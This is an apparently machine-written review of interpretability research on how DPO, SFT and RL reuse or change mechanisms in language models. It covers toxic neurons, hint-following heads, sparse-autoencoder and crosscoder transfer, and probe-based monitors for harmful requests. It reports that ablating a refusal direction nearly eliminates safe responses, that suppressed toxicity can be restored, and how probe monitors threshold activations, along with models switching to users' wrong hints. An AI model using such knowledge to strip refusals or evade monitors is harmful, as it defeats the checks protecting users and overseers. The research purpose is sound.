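In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, prefer harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

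They had already located 128 MLP neurons that promote toxic words. Neuron $i$ adds the vector $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream, with

$$m_i = g(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the neuron's input, $k_i$ determines which inputs activate it and $g$ is roughly zero for negative numbers. DPO hardly touched $k_i$ or $v_i$. Like every other parameter in the model, they kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their old values. The input changed instead. Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved $x$ away from $k_i$, so the toxic neurons fired less.

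To show that the ability was still there, Lee and colleagues multiplied $k_i$ by ten for seven of these neurons, and toxicity went back up to 0.458. This change makes the neurons fire about ten times as strongly on inputs that already activated them. It doesn't enlarge the region of inputs that activates them, as the paper claims, because it doesn't change the sign of $k_i \cdot x$. Since toxicity rose anyway, some of these neurons must still have been firing after DPO.

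This also leaves open how much of the improvement came from lowering these neurons' activations. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a follow-up that Lee co-wrote. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. This produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

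Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly over half moved away from the toxic direction and the rest moved towards it. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that moved away, they got 85% to 94% of DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and more than 100% in the other two models. Overshooting is expected, because this patch omits the neurons that moved towards the toxic direction.

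The original account was therefore right that the toxic vectors survived but wrong, at least in the larger models, about how much avoiding them mattered. Either way, predicting toxic output from the presence of these vectors in the DPO model would usually have been a mistake. Finding a mechanism is evidence of what the model could do if something activated it. To predict what the model will do, a researcher also needs to know which inputs activate the mechanism, how strongly, and what else affects the output.

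### The same heads for four kinds of hint

Gupta and colleagues followed one mechanism through every stage of training, from the base model to RL. They used four types of hint towards a wrong option: the statement "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and an earlier example that gives the same question the wrong label. Researchers usually treat these as separate biases, but patching eight attention heads at once in each of three models reversed most of the switches to the wrong option across all four types.

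A set of eight heads could still consist of specialists, two for each hint type. To rule this out, the researchers chose heads using three hint types and tested them on the fourth. In the two models tested this way, the heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches. The mechanism is less compact in Qwen-2.5-14B, where the best eight heads reversed only 44%.

They then asked whether alignment had built hint-following into these heads. They copied the base model's query and output weights for six of the heads into the Tulu-3 SFT checkpoint, which then followed 81% to 82% of hints, compared with 80% before. Copying the SFT checkpoint's first twelve layers into the base model raised its rate from 21% to 90%, so copying weights can change behaviour in this setup. The difference between the base and aligned models therefore doesn't lie in the six heads' query and output weights, though it could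 still lie in the heads' inputs.

### How prompt format distorts the comparison

Aligned models expect a chat template, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Base models have seen little of this format and often fail to answer in it at all. Gupta and colleagues therefore compared each pair of models in chat format and again in plain text. The table gives the share of answers that switched to the hinted option, among questions that both models answered correctly without the hint:

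| Model | Chat format, base | Chat format, aligned | Plain text, base | Plain text, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46% | 15% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20% | 15% | 25% | 8% |

In chat format, alignment seems to create hint-following in the first four models. In plain text, the increase appears only in OLMo, and it isn't significant when the researchers score the generated text instead of the probabilities of the option letters. The chat-format comparison covers only 31 to 51 questions per model because the four base models answered so few correctly in that format.

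Very little training is enough to carry hint-following over into chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model with LoRA on 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. After 50 training steps, the model followed hints 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the full SFT model, which had trained on thousands of times as many examples. Patching the eight heads found in Meta's chat model undid 54% to 73% of the switches. Fine-tuning on 200 code examples had nearly the same effect on behaviour, although the eight heads accounted for less of it.

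Some of this happens without any training. Putting eight generic dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's hint-following rate from 22% to 69%. In a separate test on 41 questions that the model could answer either way, the dialogue turns caused switches on 46%, while the same text without the chat roles caused none. The hint-following heads therefore seem to influence the answer once the model treats the text as a conversation. However, the short fine-tuning runs do not fully substitute for SFT, since the tuned models answered only 48% to 54% of questions correctly without a hint, compared with 73% for the SFT model.

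### Hints gain influence in the RL stage

OLMo-2's training, like Tulu-3's, ends with RL that rewards verifiably correct answers. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a hint raises the probability of the option it points to. This effect grew between DPO and the final RL checkpoint in 12 of 13 tests, although the reward does not obviously favour agreeing with the user. Eleven of the increases were significant after correction for multiple testing.

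The increases were modest. On one set of hints, the effect grew by about 7.5 percentage points in the smallest model of each pipeline, but by only 1.5 points in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, but its RL stage changed the weights 45 times less than the 8-billion-parameter model's did, so it provides little evidence about RL at that size. The training recipe as a whole made a bigger difference. Meta's chat model and Tulu-3-8B start from the same base, but hints affected Meta's model about 15 points less than Tulu's RL checkpoint.

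To find the cause of the increase, the researchers ran one checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other had produced on the same prompt, in six middle layers only. Attention patterns say which tokens each head reads from. Everything else came from the receiving checkpoint's own weights. If $E$ is the effect of the hint, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

$$M = \frac{E_{\text{after swap}} - E_{\text{own}}}{E_{\text{donor}} - E_{\text{own}}}.$$

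In Tulu, $M$ was 0.72 for the swap in one direction and 0.73 for the reverse swap. OLMo's values were lower, at 0.61 and 0.62. The models still answered correctly when there was no hint.

A swap in any six layers might disturb a model enough to change its answers, so Gupta and colleagues required in advance that the middle layers move more than twice as much of the difference as the strongest comparable set of other layers. Tulu failed this test because two random sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference, as much as the middle layers did. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the most important head for turning the hint into an answer.

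In a second round of controls, the researchers excluded layer 17 and the rest of the known circuit. All 20 new random sets in each pipeline then moved less than 30% of the difference in both directions. This is good evidence that the difference passes through the circuit's region of the network. It is weaker evidence for the six middle layers, because the researchers noticed the role of layer 17 only after the first round and reused the same questions in the second. They list 12 other preset rules that their results failed to meet, and their log of the rules has no external timestamps.

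The six layers are just below the heads that attend to the hinted letter. Adjusting only the attention of three of those heads accounted for none of the difference in Tulu and a little over a third of it in OLMo. A researcher who inspected only the heads the circuit is named after would therefore have missed most of what RL changed.

These results all come from multiple-choice questions. The circuit mattered much less when the models answered trivia questions in their own words. Patching it then reversed 15.6% of the switches in Gemma-2-2B and 7.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, where one random set of heads reached 5.4%. The swaps also used only one pair of checkpoints from each pipeline and fewer than 60 questions per pair.

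### Other mechanisms that training reuses

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) examines what models do when a document in the prompt contradicts a fact they learned in training. Prakhar Gupta worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent. Gupta and Gupta trained nine versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter chat model: three with SFT, one with DPO and five with GRPO, an RL method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

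The starting model followed the document in 56% of the decisive cases. DPO raised this by 9 percentage points and SFT on contradictory documents by 6. The RL runs changed it by 0.4 to 4 points, even though the most basic one raised its reward score from 0.44 to 0.56. One RL version directly rewarded the model for giving the document's answer, but the gain was still less than a point. The researchers suspected that the model rarely produced that answer, which would leave RL little to reinforce. They used SFT to make the answer appear more often, but RL then added only 0.1 points.

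They next disabled each of the model's 336 heads in turn and ranked the heads by the size of the effect. The trained models they checked shared seven or eight of their top eight heads with the starting model, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. A similar task that relied on memory shared none. This comparison is much stricter than measuring the overlap of large circuits.

The researchers also found a direction in the starting model's activations that separates cases where it follows the document from those where it follows its memory. The direction was still there after training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.915. Adding it to the starting model recovered 35% of DPO's gain without noticeable side effects. Subtracting it from the DPO and SFT models suppressed the behaviour to below the starting model's level. This shows that the direction still controls the behaviour, but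 not how much of the gain came from it.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* studies a broader ability, following instructions, in the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo-2. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found that all three checkpoints form a compact representation of the task as soon as the instruction ends, before they reach the question. Even in the base model, a linear probe could tell the tasks apart more than 98% of the time. Different instructions then led to similar head activity in early layers but different activity in later ones, which suggests that the representation selects a circuit. They conclude that base models already form the representation but need instruction tuning before it can select circuits. The claim about instruction tuning is less secure because it relies on tracing attention in 1-billion-parameter models, not on an intervention.

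The same experiments show a weakness in tests that change one part at a time. Copying the instruction's representation at two layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. A layer that does little alone may matter a great deal when another is active, so a researcher who tests it alone could wrongly conclude that training had left it unused.

RL can also act on a mechanism that controls whether a model reasons before answering. Qwen3 models can reason at length first or answer directly, and an empty reasoning block in the prompt is the signal to answer directly. According to *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), only five to seven attention heads in each model put at least 10% of their attention on that block. A few of the most attentive heads carry most of the signal that keeps the original model from reasoning, and RL changes the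 model through these same heads.

### Whether RL preserves more of a circuit than SFT

RL often disturbs a model's other behaviour less than SFT does. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on maths and code. Results on alignment tests shifted by an average of 1.5 percentage points after RL and 5.0 after SFT. The shift might be smaller after RL because RL preserves the model's circuits.

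In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions, using either reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They extracted a circuit of attention heads from the original model and from each trained version. The RL model's circuit kept about 68% of the heads in the original circuit, and the SFT model's circuit kept 52%.

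The original circuit has 297 of the model's 576 heads, and the new ones are about as large, so chance alone would produce much of this overlap:

| | Heads in new circuit | Original heads kept | Expected by chance | Adjusted retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 265 | 52% | 46% | 0.11 |
| RL | 296 | 68% | 51% | 0.34 |

The last column uses the adjusted retention formula and assumes a perfect repeat baseline, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report how well their method reproduces its own circuits. After the correction, RL still preserves more of the original circuit than SFT does, and its relative advantage is larger. But the SFT circuit has only slightly more in common with the original than a random one would, and the RL figure is much lower than the unadjusted 68%.

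A realistic baseline for how much repeated extractions overlap could change the interpretation again. If two extractions from the original model shared only 70% of their heads, the adjusted figures would be 0.25 for SFT and 0.89 for RL, which would mean RL had left the circuit nearly intact. Without that baseline, it's also hard to interpret the rise in RL's retention from 69.8% to 72.5% between the first and second epochs, a difference of about eight heads.

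The word "preserves" is also questionable because the paper is inconsistent about where the RL run started. According to the methods section, it started from the SFT model. In that case, RL restored about 48 of the original heads that SFT had displaced, which would be more surprising than keeping them. But in the plot of retention over time, both runs start at 100%, as if both began with the original model. The study also covers only one model.

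*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect of every connection between layers in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, using maths problems that both models in a pair solved. In the three pairs trained with RL, the average effect generally rose and depended less on a few very strong connections. On one dataset, the average rose by 7% in one pair and 13% in another. In the pair trained with DPO, the average did not rise consistently.

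Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, since RL trains on answers the model has just generated, while DPO uses a more static set of preference pairs. Their explanation is plausible, and changing how randomly the model sampled during RL gave results consistent with it. But they had only one DPO pair, built on a different model and different data from the others, so the difference may not be due to the training method. We also can't tell from a higher average whether the connections do anything new.

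By contrast, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found that on short-answer tasks, the effective number of heads sharing the work fell by 28% on average after GRPO and by 24% after SFT. According to the paper, its RL runs don't allow a matched comparison because the tasks gave RL little variation in reward to learn from. With results this mixed, it is too early to say that RL generally spreads circuits out or that SFT generally compresses them.

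### Old circuits with new gates

In the better-supported cases, training kept most of an existing mechanism and changed when it became active or how strongly it acted. DPO left GPT-2's toxic neurons intact and changed their input. Chat training made the hint-following heads active in a new format, and RL then increased the influence of hints by changing attention in and around the layers that feed those heads. When a model learned to answer from a document rather than from memorized facts, it used nearly the same eight heads as before.

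This suggests that an explanation of a DPO checkpoint is more likely to stay correct after an RL stage about which components are important than about how much they matter. The strength of the effect is closer to a reduced-form relation, because it depended on the training recipe and changed even when the new reward had no obvious connection to hints. The Lucas critique would have predicted the direction of that change poorly.

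The pattern of reuse may partly reflect how the studies were designed. Most of them tested whether training reused the mechanism behind a behaviour the starting model already showed, a design that detects reuse well but can easily miss new mechanisms. Gupta and colleagues claim only that post-training didn't build the circuit they identified, and they allow that it may have changed other parts of the model. The tests on individual heads were also limited to models with at most 14 billion parameters.

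None of the RL runs penalised the mechanism under study, either. SFT on wrong answers reversed GPT-2's name-copying heads within five epochs, and RL that consistently punished following hints might do the same to the heads described here. Or it might leave them in place and reduce their input, as DPO did with the toxic neurons. The model's answers could be identical in both cases, but in the second, a short fine-tuning run might be enough to restore the behaviour.

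## Feature dictionaries after fine-tuning

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a large model takes a lot of computing power, so researchers would like to keep using the old dictionary after a developer fine-tunes the model. For a dictionary to carry over fully, three things have to hold:

- Its entries still reconstruct the new activations accurately.
- Each feature keeps its meaning, so an entry labelled "explosives" still responds to text about explosives.
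- Changing a feature still has the same effect on the model's output.

None of these guarantees the others. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and fine-tuning changes the activation on some prompt from $5d_1$ to $5d_2$. The old dictionary reconstructs both activations perfectly, but the prompt now activates a different feature. The activation might also stay at $5d_1$ while fine-tuning changes a later layer that reads $d_1$, so that the same feature leads to a different answer.

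The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

### Base-model dictionaries in chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of base models and of their chat versions. They then replaced the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions. In Mistral-7B, the chat model predicted text almost as well as it did with its own SAE, although the base SAE used more features per token. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results. The base SAE failed in the first-generation Gemma 2B, where chat training had changed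 the weights more than usual.

The old SAEs also failed on activations with extremely large values, which make up less than 1% of the total and occur mostly at line breaks and at the token that starts every text. Fixing this in the Mistral SAE took another 5 million tokens of training, compared with 800 million to train a new SAE. Kissane and colleagues didn't check how interpretable the updated SAE's features were.

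They attributed the transfer to the similarity of the two models' activations. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose that fine-tuning mostly reuses old features but changes when they are active. They applied SAEs from six base models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to the chat versions. Switching the inputs from web text to chat conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%, while switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%.

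Galichin and colleagues examined which features were active on the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total. The two models' sets of active features had a Jaccard index of only 0.1 to 0.5. The overlap is low partly because they selected tokens with large differences. The comparison also lacks a baseline, since two equally different activations from the same model might share just as few features.

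Their causal test on refusal is more convincing. In Gemma-2-2B, they ranked the base SAE's features by how much more they responded to harmful requests than to harmless ones. They did this once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, and the two top-64 lists had only five features in common. They then used each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal in the chat model. Removing the approximation built from the chat list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base list cut it only to about 70%.

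The old dictionary therefore contained useful entries for a behaviour that chat training added later, but anyone choosing entries by studying the base model would have picked mostly the wrong ones. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, because the chat model received a chat template and the base model received plain text. The result still fits the Lucas critique fairly well, because a dictionary is like a list of economic variables, which can stay the same while the rules connecting them change.

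### Small shifts that look large through a dictionary

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked at much narrower training. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a model that had already been through instruction tuning, separately on four tasks, then passed the activations through the SAEs that Google had released for the original. Three runs used 2,000 examples each and the tool-calling run used 50. These are the cosine similarities between the original and fine-tuned models in layer 22 of 26:

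| Task | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

In layer 7, the feature similarities were higher, between 0.87 and 0.95. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial change in meaning.

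The raw figures overstate stability, though. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. An SAE can exaggerate a small shift, because a feature whose score falls just below its threshold drops to zero. Cut-offs for circuit edges can have the same effect.

Chopra could have checked for this by adding random shifts of the same size to the original activations, but reports no such control. Chopra also doesn't report reconstruction error or test whether the features still have the same effects. The results are good evidence that the old SAE would describe the fine-tuned model differently, but not that the model had reorganised its concepts.

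By the similarity measure, safety training changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, as the other tasks did. Chopra nevertheless concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts mainly the early layers, because the method listed 30 disrupted features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method lists ten features for every direction of change it flags, so these counts only mean that it flagged three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

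### Good reconstruction of a broken model

Pruning saves memory by setting some of a model's weights to zero. Like quantization, it falls outside the Lucas critique, but it shows that a low reconstruction error can mean little. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned half the weights of Gemma 3 1B and applied the SAE Google had trained on the full model. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda selects weights using both their size and how active their inputs usually are.

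| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Unexplained variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.011 | 64 |
| Half the weights removed, Wanda | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| Half the weights removed, magnitude | 0.077 | over 1,000,000 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Both pruned models were useless at predicting text, yet the old SAE still explained 98% and 92% of the variance in their activations.

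One likely reason is that a few very large coordinates account for most of the variance, so an SAE scores well if it reconstructs those accurately. Borobia and colleagues trained their own SAEs on activations rescaled so that every coordinate counted equally. These left 0.367 of the variance unexplained even in the unpruned model, although they differed from Google's SAE in other ways.

Borobia and colleagues recommend reusing a model's existing SAEs after pruning it with Wanda. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) likewise found in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* that the original SAEs performed about as well as retrained ones on pruned versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Reusing SAEs saves computing power, but researchers have to check separately that the pruned model still works.

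Refitting the dictionary creates a different problem, because the features it finds depend heavily on the random seed. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model from different seeds, only 1% to 4% of the features matched, whereas 50% to 80% matched between SAEs for the original and lightly pruned models. The researchers treat this gap as confirmation that they were measuring real effects of pruning, but the SAEs for the original and pruned models apparently shared a seed, which probably explains much of their agreement.

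They also report that features that survived pruning affected the output no more than features that didn't. To measure a feature's effect, they removed it from the SAE's reconstruction, inserted the result into the model and compared the output with the original. The measured effect includes the SAE's reconstruction errors, which are nearly the same whichever feature they remove and could easily hide a real difference between the two groups.

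### Features that only look new

A crosscoder avoids matching separate dictionaries by learning one for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, credit Lindsey and colleagues (2024) with introducing the method. For each text $x$, the crosscoder uses both models' activations to compute a single strength $f_j(x)$ for each feature $j$. It then reconstructs each model with that model's own directions:

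$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

The standard version minimises the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

If only the chat model uses a feature, its base direction should shrink to nothing. The relative decoder norm measures this:

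$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right).$$

Minder and colleagues count features between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, those above 0.9 as chat-only and those below 0.1 as base-only. They show that the sparsity penalty can make a feature chat-only even when both models have the concept, so chat training may not have created the concept.

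One cause is shrinkage. For a single concept contributing strength $a$ to a model's activations, the crosscoder learns the strength $d$ that minimises $(a-d)^2 + \lambda d$, which is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets strengths of 0.8 and 0. Its relative norm is 1, so it looks new even though the base model already had it.

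The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active on the same texts. If the base and chat directions each have length 1, one shared feature adds $f(1+1) = 2f$ to the penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$. The two separate features add $f + f = 2f$, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature.

Minder and colleagues propose a test called latent scaling, which checks whether a supposedly chat-only feature helps to explain the base model's activations. It finds the multiple of the feature that fits them best,

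$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2,$$

and divides it by the equivalent number for the chat model. The ratio is near 0 for a feature that is specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. They also recommend BatchTopK, a training method that replaces the penalty with a fixed budget of active features. Splitting a concept then uses up two places in the budget, and nothing pushes weak contributions to zero.

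In Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 of the standard crosscoder's features were labelled chat-only, but most failed the scaling test. Most chat-only features from BatchTopK passed. The researchers then added the top-ranked features to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the features with the highest relative norms reduced the difference from the chat model's own predictions by 50% over the first nine tokens, compared with 6% for the other half. In the standard crosscoder, features with higher relative norms were not more useful.

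Some chat-specific features respond to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% of the chat-specific features are active mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. But the dictionary is far from complete, because over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did.

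A chat-specific feature may also be a direction that the base model already had. The crosscoder uses the same strength $f_j(x)$ for both models, so one feature can't represent a direction that is active on different texts in each. If chat training made an existing direction active on harmful requests, the crosscoder would need an extra chat-only feature to describe the change. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish such cases from new concepts. Their chat-specific features are therefore compatible with Galichin and colleagues' claim that chat training mostly reuses existing features.

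### SFT and RL on the same problems

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to compare SFT with RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same 47,000 maths problems. SFT trained the models to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, while RL rewarded correct final answers.

Their measure divides the length of a feature's direction in the tuned model by the sum of its lengths in the base and tuned models, so shared features are again near 0.5. Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training. After SFT, many features were above 0.8 and some existed only in the base model, while after RL very few were at either extreme. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also trained a crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together, and attributed far more of its features to SFT than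 to RL.

Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder at each of five checkpoints and listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early on, while lists from neighbouring RL checkpoints had almost no features in common until near the end. The researchers conclude that SFT adds specialised features early and then mostly adjusts their strength, whereas RL changes the model less, and more gradually.

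The smaller effect of RL fits Rojas Nunez and colleagues' finding that RL kept more of a circuit's original heads. But the learning rate for SFT was 50 times that for RL, so SFT may have changed more features simply because it took larger steps. The crosscoders were also trained with a kind of penalty that can make shared features look new.

The evidence about timing is weaker. If RL hardly moves any feature away from 0.5, noise can determine which 50 rank highest, and the lists will change even if the model doesn't. Shi and colleagues also don't explain how they matched features between separately trained crosscoders, although they warn elsewhere that the feature numbers in such crosscoders may not match.

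RL on maths also improved some scores in other subjects. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the smaller Qwen model rose from 78.5% to 89.5% after RL and fell to 51.8% after SFT. To explain the gains from RL, Shi and colleagues took questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model didn't. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model across five question sets, and found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. The table shows how accuracy on such questions changed, in percentage points, when they set these features to zero in the RL model or to a fixed high value in the base model. They did not use LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features.

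| Question set | Qwen3-4B, zeroed in RL model | Qwen3-4B, raised in base model | Qwen2.5-7B, zeroed in RL model | Qwen2.5-7B, raised in base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
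| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that these features control generalisation. However, they selected the questions so that the RL model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, which means any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. On questions with four options, guessing at random would raise the base model's score by 25 points, and picking at random from the three options it had not chosen would raise it by about 33.

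Most of the gains are close to or below what random guessing would produce. PIQA has only two options, so random guessing would gain 50 points, more than either model gained. The clearest exceptions are the gains of 56 points on SciQ and 36 points on CommonsenseQA, which has five options. Without a control that changes random features, the gains are weak evidence that the chosen features matter more than others.

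### Old directions with new effects

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction that survives fine-tuning but has a different effect afterwards. They studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the reasoning of its R1 model.

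Ward and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model's reasoning texts through the base model. They averaged its activations at positions about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking step, then subtracted its average activation over all the texts. Adding the resulting direction to layer 10 of the fine-tuned model increased backtracking about as effectively as adding a direction computed from the fine-tuned model's own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction caused backtracking when added to the base model.

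A crosscoder might well classify this direction as shared, and in a sense correctly. But a researcher who ran a steering experiment on the base model would have concluded that the direction has nothing to do with backtracking. That is wrong for the fine-tuned model, because the parts of the network that respond to the direction had changed.

The direction doesn't simply raise the probability of the word "Wait". It is active in a lot of text without backtracking and sometimes inactive when the model backtracks, so Ward and colleagues think it's one of several signals involved. They tested only one pair of models, and random noise also made the fine-tuned model write "Wait" somewhat more often.

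*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. A base model with 270 million parameters had more tool-specific SAE features than its instruction-tuned version, but steering the base model was ineffective.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They trained SAEs with only 5 to 15 features on sentences from a reasoning model's output to find categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result. In one of these SAEs, about 93% of the features matched across random seeds. For each category, they then learned a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step.

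In the combined system, the base model writes the answer. Whenever the two models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the system adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The measure of success is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{combined accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{reasoning model's accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}.$$

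Across three sets of maths problems, recovery averaged 76% for four models trained only with RL. The system steered about 5% to 12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report average recovery of 11% for models trained with SFT on another model's reasoning. That average seems to include a model trained with SFT followed by RL, and without that model it is about 8%.

The fairest comparison is between two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B that had similar accuracy on the MATH500 problems (96% after RL and 98% after SFT). Recovery was 60% for the RL model and 15% for the SFT model. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while SFT teaches new mechanisms or changes old ones. They also tested the pair of models Ward and colleagues had studied, and recovery was between −6% and 1%. This fits Ward and colleagues' failure to produce backtracking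 in the base model.

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that low recovery could also mean the method failed to find the right vectors. High recovery overstates what the base model can do alone, because the reasoning model guides it whenever the two models disagree. In two of the RL pairs, choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions cut it to 28% in the larger model and below zero in the smaller one.

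*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) instead describes reasoning training as a global reorganisation. It models a chain of reasoning as a sequence of switches between internal states, and finds that the switching patterns are more differentiated in reasoning models than in their base models. This conflicts with the idea that reasoning training makes only local changes. It is compatible with the reuse of old directions, because a model can use the same features in a new order.

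## Fixed probes on updated models

A probe predicts a single property from a model's activations, whereas a feature dictionary is meant to describe the activations as a whole. Developers use probes as alarms because the model already computes the activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. But a developer who keeps using the same probe after every update assumes that the activations still mean what they did when the probe was trained.

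### From activation to alarm

A monitor for harmful requests typically works in four steps:

1. The model processes a prompt, and the monitor takes the activation $h$ at a chosen layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
2. The probe turns it into a score, $s = w \cdot h + b$, using numbers $w$ and $b$ that the developer fitted to labelled examples.
3. The monitor compares the score with a fixed threshold $T$.
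4. If $s \ge T$, the monitor raises an alarm, and the system blocks the prompt or sends it to a slower check.

The developer sets $T$ using prompts known to be harmless. With 1,000 of them and a target of 1% false alarms, $T$ is near the tenth-highest score.

Two measures describe how well this works. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that set off the alarm:

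$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{harmful}} > s_{\text{harmless}}), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(T) = P(s_{\text{harmless}} \ge T).$$

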